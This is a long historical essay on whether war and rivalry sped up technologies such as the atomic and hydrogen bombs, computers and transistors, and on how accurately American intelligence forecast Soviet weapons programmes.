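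But without the race, the improved centrifuge might not have appeared in the early 1950s. Steenbeck and Zippe worked on it in the Soviet Union, which wanted enriched uranium because it was racing to build a bomb. Elster's complaint about Fogel's early cars applies here too, because a world without the race might also have lacked the people who fixed the centrifuge. The fixes were simple enough that someone would probably have found them, but perhaps only once power companies wanted enriched fuel.

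By about 1960, it was obvious that centrifuges had made weapons-grade material easier to obtain. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quotes Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee as saying that they had put it within reach of "not just a few but of many nations". The United States began to restrict the technology in 1960, too late to contain it. At least twenty countries have since built or acquired centrifuges, and Kemp argues in later work that nearly all states could build a basic one without foreign help.

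### Would the bomb never have come?

The fact that five countries had atomic bombs by 1964 is weaker evidence than it seems that somebody would eventually have built one without the war. Stalin started his crash programme because of the American bomb, and Britain, France and China decided to build theirs when at least one other country already had the bomb. Without the first bomb, much of the reason for the others would also have been missing.

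The better argument is that every capable government would have had to decline, decade after decade. We can illustrate this with a hazard rate. Suppose that from January 1939 there was a fixed chance each year that some government would commit to a bomb, and that it then took five years to build:

| Yearly chance of a commitment | Even odds of a first bomb by | Chance of no commitment within 50 years |
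|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1950 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1957 | 8% |
| 2% | 1978 | 36% |

These yearly chances are only examples, since nobody knows the true one, but they show how different "later" is from "never". Belfield's delay of a decade fits a yearly chance of somewhat more than 5%. The bomb would more likely than not still be unbuilt in 1989 only if the chance stayed below about 1.5% a year (allowing for the five years of building), even as reactors spread and enrichment became cheaper.

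In reality the chance would have jumped whenever two industrial powers became afraid of each other, and there's no reason to think a world without the Second World War would have gone fifty years without such a crisis. The chance could also have fallen, for example if governments had agreed to inspect one another's reactors before anyone had a weapon. Belfield speculates that international control would have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. That is possible, but his argument is about limiting weapons that states had already learned to build. Preventing the first weapon would have required inspectors to find any secret plant, and a centrifuge plant is small and easy to hide.

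There is little support for the idea that the bomb would never have been built. A first test in the 1950s is a reasonable guess for a world without the war but with Nazi Germany still rearming. In Yglesias's scenario, where Hitler never takes power and no other great power is especially frightening, the 1960s or later seem more likely. Both guesses depend far more on when a government would have become frightened enough to fund the work than on what physicists still had to discover.

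## Would the hydrogen bomb have come later without a crash programme?

In 1949 the American government seriously considered not building a hydrogen bomb, and its scientific advisers recommended against it. This makes the counterfactual easier to study than the one for the atomic bomb, because we only have to change one decision. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, estimated that if the government had taken that advice, the first full hydrogen bomb would have come about three years later than it did.

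### How a hydrogen bomb works

A hydrogen bomb uses fusion as well as fission. In fusion, light nuclei join and release energy. The fuel is deuterium, usually with some tritium, a form of hydrogen with two neutrons. These nuclei repel each other, so they fuse in quantity only at enormous temperatures, and designers needed a fission bomb to start the reaction. Fusion fuel has no critical mass, so in principle a bomb can contain as much of it as an aircraft can carry.

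Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, describe several ways of combining the two reactions:

- A boosted bomb is a fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium gas in its core. Fusion in the gas releases extra neutrons, which split more of the plutonium.
- The Soviet *Sloika*, or "layer cake", alternated shells of uranium and fusion fuel, which chemical explosives squeezed from outside.
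- The "classical Super" was a cylinder of liquid deuterium with a fission bomb at one end. The fusion was supposed to spread along the cylinder like a flame.
- The Teller–Ulam design puts a fission bomb at one end of a heavy case and a separate capsule of fusion fuel at the other. Radiation from the fission bomb compresses the capsule before it ignites.

Only the last of these led to the modern hydrogen bomb. In 1949 nobody had thought of it, and the debate in Washington was about the classical Super, which would not have worked.

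### The decision of 1949 and 1950

American physicists had discussed a hydrogen bomb since 1942 but did little work on it after the war. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, later recalled that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for eleven months in total. On 23 August 1949, even he put it last on a list of subjects for a weapons meeting. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb six days later. By mid-October, Teller was calling for an all-out effort and warning that the American position would be "hopeless" if the Soviets got there first.

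No technical discovery in those weeks explains the change. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes how Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez told a leading senator that the Soviets might already be ahead. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and argued that a country unable to match the American output of ordinary atomic bombs had every reason to concentrate on a bigger one. Like Compton's warning about Germany in 1942, theirs was an inference about what a clever rival would do and was not based on intelligence about the rival's actual work.

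The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for advice. At its meeting at the end of October, the committee supported more fissile material, better fission bombs and research on boosting, but opposed an all-out effort on the Super. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The members argued that if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the American stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate.

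The General Advisory Committee advised against a crash programme, but York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, stresses its estimate that a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of success within five years. Truman rejected the committee's advice and publicly ordered work to continue on 31 January 1950. Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying four days earlier. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, say that the revelations definitely influenced a second order six weeks later, for an all-out programme.

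Most of the scientists in the debate had changed sides at least once. Galison and Bernstein trace their positions:

| | During the war | Late 1945 | 1947–48 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | For, at low priority | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviets built one |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Paid little attention | For |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

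These changes had more to do with relations with the Soviet Union than with the physics. After Hiroshima many scientists hoped for international control of atomic energy, and Arthur Compton wrote that he and his colleagues would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with a hydrogen bomb. When negotiations failed, Compton and Fermi came to support developing it. But the Soviet test pushed Lawrence and Oppenheimer in opposite directions, so fear of a rival didn't determine how scientists responded.

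### What happened from 1951 to 1955

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | George (US) | Radiation from a large fission bomb ignites a small amount of deuterium and tritium |
| May 1951 | Item (US) | First boosted bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | Mike (US) | First Teller–Ulam device; 10 megatons, equal to 10 million tons of TNT |
| November 1952 | King (US) | Largest pure fission bomb ever built; 0.5 megatons |
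| 12 August 1953 | "Joe-4" (USSR) | The *Sloika*; 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | Bravo (US) | Teller–Ulam bomb that an aircraft could carry, with slight changes; 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | RDS-37 (USSR) | First Soviet two-stage bomb; 1.6 megatons, deliberately reduced to about half its full power |

It is debatable which of these was the first hydrogen bomb. Mike weighed about 80 tons and needed refrigeration equipment to keep its deuterium liquid, so it was not a usable weapon. The *Sloika* was usable, but designers could not enlarge it indefinitely, and American experts usually deny that it was a "true" hydrogen bomb. The *Sloika* got about 20% of its energy from fusion, the same share as Mike, and Carson Mark, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, saw no reason not to call it a hydrogen bomb. York's argument is about multi-megaton bombs of the Teller–Ulam type.

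### York's two alternative worlds

York supposes that Truman takes the committee's advice in full. The United States starts no programme for the Super, but it works harder on fission bombs and boosting. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests the *Sloika* in August 1953, as it did in reality.

At that point the United States isn't behind. It has already tested King, which is slightly more powerful than the *Sloika*, and probably did so before November 1952, because the actual date of that test series depended on when Mike was ready. American scientists find signs of fusion in the Soviet fallout, and Washington launches the crash programme it had refused in 1950. In reality about 33 months passed between Truman's order and Mike:

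August 1953 + 33 months ≈ spring 1956

York thinks a later programme would have gone a little faster than the actual one. Theoretical work would have continued in the meantime, and the 1951 boosting test would have supplied data on fusion. The first fast electronic computers, which were barely running when Los Alamos planned Mike, would have been in regular use. He therefore estimates that the American test would have taken place between September 1955 and April 1956.

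York's two worlds differ only in when the Soviet Union catches up:

| | What happened | "Most probable" world | "Worst plausible" world |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash programme | Early 1950 | After August 1953 | After August 1953 |
| First American multi-megaton test | November 1952 | September 1955 – April 1956 | September 1955 – April 1956 |
| First Soviet multi-megaton test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

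In the first alternative, the Soviet bomb comes late because Soviet designers don't have the 1952 Mike test to show them that a far better design exists. In the second, they build the bomb without that help, and the two countries finish within months of each other. York concludes that even this would not have endangered the United States. Wellerstein (2012), in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*, agrees, and notes that in 1955 the Americans had 3,057 fission bombs and the Soviets had 200.

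York was asking whether restraint would have been dangerous, so he assumed the Soviets would respond to it as little as was reasonable. In both of his scenarios the United States still races, but it starts three and a half years later, when a Soviet test prompts it. His three-year delay is therefore the effect of waiting for a rival to move first, and doesn't show how long the bomb would have taken without a rival.

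### Would anyone have thought of the design?

York's dates assume that American physicists starting in 1953 would have found the Teller–Ulam design about as quickly as they did after 1950. That is doubtful if the discovery was a fluke, and Hans Bethe thought it nearly was. In a secret 1952 history, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained, he wrote that it "came about by a series of accidents".

Early work in the crash programme showed that its original plan was wrong. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the classical Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. The reactors that made one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about eleven Nagasaki-type bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the deuterium ignited, it would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace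 it.

Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using the shock from one fission bomb to compress a separate charge. Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation instead, extrapolating from the George test, which the laboratory was then preparing and which happened to move energy by radiation. The test's planners had considered two other mechanisms, and Bethe called the choice largely accidental. Bethe also believed that the discouraging results of 1950 would have led almost any scientist to give up.

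York calls the George test a response to the Soviet fission test, so without the push of late 1949 Teller might not have had that example. The programme also kept good physicists on a problem that looked hopeless. But Ulam got the idea of compression while trying to improve fission bombs, work that the advisory committee wanted to continue. According to Bethe, the calculations that ruled out the classical Super could also have been done earlier, since the data were available. A less hurried programme might therefore have wasted less time on that design.

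Bethe wanted to show that the programme had not been slow and that Fuchs could not have given the Soviets anything useful. Teller replied that the old and new designs were more alike than Bethe claimed, and that Fuchs himself had worked with John von Neumann on a version of radiation implosion by 1946. Each man's account of how hard the idea was suited his side of a political argument. The best independent evidence is that Soviet physicists had the same idea within three years, though only after the Mike test.

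Physicists had a workable idea for the atomic bomb before any government paid for factories, but Truman committed the country to the hydrogen bomb about 13 months before there was a workable idea for it. Building it then took about 20 months, and the Soviets needed about 22 months from their first record of the idea to their test. Since construction was fairly quick on both sides, most of the uncertainty in York's dates is about when someone would have had the idea. A race can bring the idea forward by putting more people to work on the problem, but it can't guarantee when the idea will come.

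### Did the first American test help the Soviets?

Hirsch and Mathews argue that fallout from American testing revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb. In a Teller–Ulam bomb, the compressed fuel produces so many neutrons in so small a space that nearby uranium nuclei absorb several in quick succession, forming very heavy isotopes. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in the debris from Mike. A skilled analyst could infer from such debris that something much stronger than chemical explosives had compressed the fuel. Bethe thought that the Soviets had probably made this inference, and that they would then have needed about three years to build their bomb. He also said that British scientists had told him they got the idea from Soviet debris of 1955, which the Americans had shared with them.

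Others doubt that fallout reveals so much. Carson Mark didn't believe that the Soviets could have worked out Mike's construction this way, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. In *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (1991) argues that signs of intense neutron exposure would not have been enough without a further clue. Hirsch and Mathews admit they don't know whether the Soviets used the information. Wellerstein reports that the Soviets later claimed to have bungled the analysis. A Russian physics journal translated Hirsch and Mathews's article in the hope that weapons designers would respond, and Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996) eventually did in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Khariton was scientific head of the main Soviet weapons laboratory from 1946 to 1992, so he was in a position to know, but he also had a reputation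 to protect.

The Soviet archives are more persuasive than either side's recollections. Wellerstein and Geist found the first record of the two-stage idea in a short memo that Yakov Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov wrote in January 1954. The memo's sketch shows a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a *Sloika* at the other. This suggests that the idea grew out of the Soviets' own work, since they needed something stronger than chemical explosives to squeeze the *Sloika* hard enough. Even after they had their own design, they were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle, which would be unlikely if they had learned it from Mike's debris. Wellerstein and Geist add that if the security services had stolen the secret, they would probably have boasted about it by now to discredit Sakharov, who became a dissident.

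Mike could still have had the simpler effect that York had in mind, since Soviet designers didn't need to analyse any fallout to learn that a much bigger explosion was possible. But they kept planning larger versions of the *Sloika* during the fourteen months between Mike and the memo, so the test may have encouraged them without showing them which design to pursue.

Those larger versions also make the "substantial lead" that York expected the United States to keep in his "most probable" world look much less certain. By August 1955 the Soviets had a *Sloika* ready to test with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, and they held it back only because the two-stage bomb was nearly finished. York could not have known this in 1975. Without the two-stage idea, the Soviets would presumably have tested it, and they might have had the most powerful bomb in the world for some months before the Americans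 tested theirs. It would have used about four times as much nuclear explosive material as the bomb that replaced it, and it might have fallen short of its predicted yield. The American stockpile would still have been far larger.

A rival's success also affected other countries very unevenly. Bethe noted that France was well ahead of China in fission bombs, yet took much longer to build a hydrogen bomb. He could not explain how China had built one so fast.

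### Would the Soviets have held back?

Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch in October 1949 that if the United States didn't build the hydrogen bomb, the Soviets wouldn't either, but the evidence is against him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, Sakharov's mentor, Igor Tamm, was helping to study a Soviet hydrogen bomb by June 1948, more than a year before the Soviets had a fission bomb. By 1949 the Soviets had recorded the layered design and the solid fusion fuel that they used in 1953. Holloway also doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint, according to Amok Dispatch's summary of his book.

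The Soviet effort was not independent of the American one, however. Fuchs had described the American work in detail, and Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996) accepts that espionage helped the early Soviet theory, although many important ideas were original. Nor did anyone test whether Stalin would stop. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. Vannevar Bush wanted to postpone Mike and propose a ban on such tests. He thought the ban would enforce itself because each side could detect the other's explosions. York thinks mutual restraint had much less than an even chance and would have depended on delaying the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power.

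The best guide to a world without a Soviet bomb to fear is what the Americans planned before the Soviet test of August 1949. In March 1947 Oppenheimer proposed giving the Super a low priority. He thought physicists could settle whether it was feasible at some point between 1952 and 1967, but no earlier. Two and a half years later, his committee thought a concerted effort would probably produce the weapon by 1954. At the pace he proposed in 1947, the United States might not have had a hydrogen bomb until the 1960s.

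## Did war speed up other technologies?

The atomic bomb may not be typical, because only governments had a use for one. Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, studied technologies that civilians also came to want: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan 2006) concludes that without American military spending, commercial development would have been "substantially delayed" in every case. Ruttan estimates how long the delay would have been in only a few of them.

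### Ruttan's case

Ruttan emphasizes both what the armed forces bought and the research they funded. The first versions of a new technology are usually expensive and unreliable, and manufacturers improve them by making more, so someone has to buy the early ones. He argues that private investors rarely wait even ten years for a return, while each of the technologies he studied needed decades of public support before it could cover its costs.

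The Boeing 707 is his clearest example. Boeing's engineers began thinking about a jet airliner in the late 1940s, but early sales seemed unlikely to cover the cost of developing one. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker, which would refuel bombers in flight, solved the problem. Military money also supported semiconductors. By 1953 the Army was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. As late as 1960, defence accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales.

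*Military Procurement and Technology Development* (Ruttan, 2005) gives a similar history of computers. The Army paid for ENIAC, the electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1946. Office equipment manufacturers showed little interest in selling such machines, and IBM did not enter the market until the Korean War prompted it to. The first IBM 701 to leave the company went to Los Alamos in 1953. IBM then built 54 computers for SAGE, an air defence system that detected hostile aircraft and selected interceptors. This work helped IBM learn to manufacture a fully transistorised commercial machine.

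Ruttan takes his estimate of the delay from Paul Edwards and Kenneth Flamm, who argued that military support brought modern computers forward by at least a decade. Computers helped American productivity growth recover starting in the early 1990s, so he infers that without military support, computers would have made their main contribution to growth in the twenty-first century. This inference applies the same ten-year estimate to a later event, so it isn't separate evidence of a delay.

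His book also suggests a delay of "at least another decade" for the internet. He is more cautious about aircraft, and calls it an open question whether an airliner as good as the Douglas DC-3 would have been available before the Second World War. His strongest claim is about nuclear power, which he thinks nobody would have developed at all. The civilian route through research reactors that Yglesias imagined makes that claim hard to defend.

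Much of this happened during the Cold War, when the United States feared the Soviet Union but wasn't fighting it. So if Ruttan is right, his cases are evidence about rivalry at least as much as about war.

### Would civilians have done it anyway?

Brauer (2007), an economist who co-edits a journal on peace and security, writes in *Review article* that the "standard of evidence is low" in Ruttan's book and that all six of its case studies are "under-researched". He accepts that military money shaped these technologies, but objects that Ruttan follows how each one developed and hardly considers how else it might have developed.

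Brauer suggests other ways these technologies might have developed. Konrad Zuse in Germany and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States had working digital computers by 1941. The US government could have given the money for computer networks to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that took over some of this work in the 1980s. German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, so airliners might have developed from them. An Army missile launched the first American satellite in January 1958, but Vanguard, a rocket based on earlier ones for studying the weather, launched another only six weeks later.

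The Vanguard example is unusual in this debate because it includes an estimate of the delay. Without the Army's missile, the first American satellite would have launched about six weeks later. But Vanguard was also a military project, run by a Navy laboratory, and the payload on its failed first attempt weighed only 3.2 pounds. We can therefore infer little from it about when anyone would have paid for a rocket that could launch a communications satellite.

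The early computers are good evidence that somebody would have invented the computer without military funding. Ruttan's estimate of a decade, however, is mostly about how long it would have taken to turn such machines into an industry. Brauer's suggestion about the National Science Foundation would also work only if the government were willing to spend the money, and Ruttan points out that in the United States, only agriculture and health have won lasting public support for developing commercial technology. The airships are the least convincing alternative because jet airliners are several times as fast.

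Brauer's best objection is that Ruttan chose six cases that were all successes with military money behind them. Brauer mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, which had yet to produce any widely useful technology, and the shipping container, a civilian invention that helped the armed forces. Ruttan himself names biotechnology as an exception. Foundations and civilian agencies paid for more than three decades of research before drug and farming companies entered the field in the 1970s. To learn how often military money is necessary, we would have to count the failures and the civilian successes too.

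Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a 2015 review that focuses on the aircraft chapter, is less critical of Ruttan and notes that he claims only that progress would have been slower. Its account of the jet engine supports both sides. In Britain, Frank Whittle built a prototype with private money after the Air Ministry had judged his proposal too radical. In Germany, Hans von Ohain built one in his garage and then won over the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel. The two air ministries paid for serious development only after that. As with the bomb, the idea cost little, but the later stages needed a funder with a great deal of money.

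### What wartime research contracts changed

People often cite the Manhattan Project as a model for research in a crisis. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, point out that it was one of dozens of programmes begun by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency through which Vannevar Bush ran American war research. The others included radar, mass-produced penicillin and malaria treatments.

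Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected all 2,254 of the agency's contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices. They traced 3,137 patented inventions to wartime funding, including some from the Manhattan Project. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

They then divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded. Their main equation relates this share to the number of patents in every year from 1930 to 1970:

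ln(patents) = βₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Boston always having had more inventors than a farming county. The year effect removes anything that changed patenting everywhere by the same proportion. βₜ then measures how closely the change in a cluster's patenting by year *t* followed its wartime funding.

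Before 1940, the clusters that later received the most money from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) were not growing faster than the others, so the agency probably wasn't just picking places that were about to take off. After the war they pulled ahead. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, when the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

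Middlesex County, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) housed the main radar laboratory, is the extreme case. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level, and by 1965 had climbed to more than ten times that level. Across the country, the gains came entirely from counties that had been in the top 5% for patents in the 1930s. Continued government funding doesn't explain the gains, because the effect was similar in clusters that received little of it. Gross and Sampat think that firms and inventors attracted one another once the war had given them a start.

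The wartime money also changed what Americans invented. In the technologies with the most OSRD funding, American patenting grew over 50% more after the war than British and French patenting.

This is strong evidence about the location and direction of invention, but it doesn't show when radar or modern electronics would have arrived without a war. Clusters compete for people, so if an engineer moves from Ohio to Massachusetts, the gap between the two widens even though the country has no more engineers. Gross and Sampat say they can't separate these effects. Comparing America with Britain and France doesn't help with the date, because those countries had been in the same war. Patent counts also don't show when a technology first worked. The pattern across counties could be the same whether the war brought microwave radar forward by two years or by twenty.

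The closest their article comes to a date is a remark in MIT's 1946 history of its radar laboratory that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years, though MIT was not a neutral judge. In the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), an interview with both researchers, Sampat also warns against generalising too freely from what was probably the biggest shock to federal research funding in American history.

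### The transistor came later because of the war

Bell Laboratories developed the transistor, the small switch and amplifier that replaced the vacuum tube, for a commercial purpose. It wanted a faster, smaller and more reliable component for telephone equipment. Bell's researchers began looking for a solid amplifier in 1936, according to IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation. From 1939 the company moved them to other projects. They resumed in 1945 and showed their managers a working transistor in December 1947.

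IEEE-USA speculates that without the war's interruption, the researchers might have had a transistor in 1941. They needed between two and three years once they resumed work, and two years from 1939 is 1941. But this assumes that nothing they used in 1947 came out of the war. Gross and Sampat place semiconductors among the fields where wartime funding accounted for the largest share of patents in the 1940s, so by 1945 the researchers may have known a good deal that they hadn't in 1939.

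IEEE-USA concludes that war delayed the transistor's invention but sped up its adoption, which seems about right. It also asks whether transistor hearing aids could have gone on sale in 1946 instead of 1952. The 1946 date is harder to accept, because military customers helped make the transistor cheap to mass-produce. Without them, a transistor invented in 1941 might have taken more than five years to reach the shops.

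The economist John Quiggin argues in a 2015 essay on Crooked Timber that war makes development urgent at the expense of research, and that the science behind penicillin, jets, computers and nuclear energy dates from the 1920s and 1930s. War also interrupted some work directly. Allied bombs wrecked Konrad Zuse's computers, and he couldn't resume his work for years.

One reader of the essay replied that most of the wartime resources came out of household consumption and postponed investment. Another argued that societies normally spend too little on science, and that spending as much in peacetime is harder politically. Both are good answers about money, but researchers were scarcer, and those doing war work had to put off whatever they would otherwise have discovered. *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020), an earlier version of their article, reports that by the autumn of 1941 OSRD's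 work already involved 78% of the top American physicists and 52% of the top chemists.

The agency's first condition for any project was that it help win the current war. It gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because it regarded rockets as weapons for future wars. The German army had similarly given up on slow projects, including the bomb. A war therefore tends to speed up whatever can be ready in time and hold back the rest. A long rivalry without much fighting has no such deadline, which may be why the Cold War did more for the transistor than the Second World War did.

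### Which technologies depend most on rivalry?

Rivalry seems to affect a technology's arrival date most when the technology is very expensive to develop, has no early customers and has obvious military value. The atomic bomb had all three features. Technologies that lack one of them can usually be developed without rivalry.

Electric power was expensive, but people wanted to buy it. A main aim of the research team that Thomas Edison assembled in 1876 was to develop a system for generating and distributing it, and Ruttan says that its initial development took place entirely within the private sector. Biotechnology had few customers for decades and little military value at first, but governments and foundations were willing to fund medical research. Governments can therefore have reasons other than rivalry to support research that takes decades to produce products.

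Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over the internet, had great military value but cost very little to invent. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency thought of it first, but the government kept their work secret until 1997, so it did not make online commerce arrive any sooner. Online commerce grew from the version that Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle invented independently in 1976 for civilian use.

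The last column of this table is a rough judgement, not a measurement:

| Technology | Cost before it was useful | Early civilian customers | Likely effect of military rivalry on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Very high | None | Several years earlier, perhaps decades |
| Large rockets | Very high | Almost none | Several years earlier, perhaps more |
| Jet airliners | High | Airlines, but too few at first to cover development | Some years earlier |
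| Electronic computers | Moderate | Few before the 1950s | Up to a decade earlier |
| Transistors | Low to invent, high to mass-produce | The telephone company | Invention little changed; cheap production some years earlier |
| Public-key cryptography | Very low | Few until online commerce | Almost none |

A technology can also become less sensitive to rivalry as it matures. Military and space buyers dominated semiconductor demand until well into the 1970s, but civilian demand eventually took over. The shift came sooner for aircraft. According to Ruttan, military work was no longer a dynamic source of new technology for airliners by the early 1970s. Once a technology has enough paying civilian customers, as AI now does, the end of a military rivalry removes only part of its funding.

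## How well have states judged their rivals' progress?

States have often misjudged their rivals' progress by several years, in both directions. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb almost four years later than it came. In the late 1950s they forecast far more Soviet heavy bombers and long-range missiles than the Soviets built, and in the 1960s they forecast too few missiles. Nearly all the detailed record is American, because historians still know little about what Soviet intelligence predicted.

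### The first Soviet bomb

When the Second World War ended, American guesses about when the Soviets would build an atomic bomb varied widely. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, Groves expected it to take them 20 years, and Truman thought they would "never" match the American achievement. Intelligence analysts' estimates were more accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) gives most of the estimates below.

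| Date of estimate | When analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | "at some time between 1950 and 1953" |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 "most probable" |
| July 1948 (British) | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probable |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
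| **29 August 1949** | **The Soviet Union tests its first bomb** |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable |

Burr (2009) found that CIA analysts made the estimate in the last row, which repeats the 1953 date, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it. An American aircraft had already picked up radioactive debris from the test, but the analysts had little contact with the people studying the debris.

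Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, told Congress that the agency's estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb had been wrong by only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, which the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) had called the earliest date even "remotely possible". The error was nearly four years when measured from the date the analysts thought most likely. The first American estimate, made in 1946, was the best. Steury observes that further analysis made the later ones more precise but less accurate.

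CIA analysts had little information about Soviet nuclear work because the secret police ran the sites and Soviet physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. The analysts used prewar geological surveys to estimate the Soviet supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure, and assumed that each stage would take the Soviets about as long as it had taken the Americans.

Better evidence came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. A source there reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In June 1947 the analysts worked out that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but they then dismissed the idea because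 they estimated that the Soviets didn't have enough ore. Even in their "worst case", they expected the first bomb no earlier than January 1950.

A State Department note attached to the July 1949 estimate explains that military planners "place a premium on being safe", so the estimates assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. The estimates were still too optimistic because they started from the wrong facts.

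The historian Vince Houghton blames poor organisation. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American intelligence on the German bomb was "immensely successful" because Groves controlled all of it, while nobody had the same control over intelligence on the Soviet bomb. That seems generous to Groves, who took most of a year to accept what the British had told him about Germany. It also doesn't explain Bitterfeld, where accurate information reached the right analysts and they didn't believe it.

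American forecasts rose abruptly after the test. In 1948 the CIA had expected the Soviets to have at most 50 bombs in 1955; by April 1950 American analysts expected 200 by mid-1954. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, calls this a gross overestimate, but Wellerstein's figure of 200 Soviet bombs in 1955 suggests that the forecast was only about a year early. The estimate of what the Soviets already had was worse. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, notes that in August 1950 the CIA credited them with 25 bombs when they had no stockpile of ready weapons.

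### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviets flew ten new Bison heavy bombers past a reviewing stand near Moscow, then flew the same ten past again in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Allowing for planes under repair, they estimated that the Soviets might have 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably all the Bisons in existence.

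American analysts then forecast a force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap". The Soviets never had more than 150, plus about 50 used to refuel other aircraft in flight. In March 1956 the forecasters acknowledged that they had to rely partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements", and they judged that those leaders would want a great many bombers. They added that the Soviets might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which is roughly what happened.

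The correction took about three years. Photographs from U-2 spy planes and closer study of Soviet aircraft factories brought the numbers down. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written for the White House, compares two successive estimates. The 1957 estimate was that the Soviets would have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 150.

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* reports that the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers in response to this false alarm. But the pressure for more bombers began before the air display. In January 1948, a presidential commission had already asked for 120 more than Truman thought advisable (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). The bomber gap gave people who already wanted a larger fleet a better argument.

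### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. From 1954 to March 1957, American analysts were nearly right in predicting that the Soviets would have their first ten ready to fire in 1960 or 1961.

Then the Soviets successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. The analysts brought their date forward to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a very large force. The table uses Garthoff's figures to show how their main forecasts turned out, along with some less famous ones from the same years.

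| Date of estimate | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | About 70 |
| 1954–57 | Medium bombers level off at about 700 by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles by mid-1961, and no more after that | 709 by 1964 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963 | About 209 |
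| June 1961 (Air Force only) | Up to 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966 | The Soviets reached this number in 1971 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
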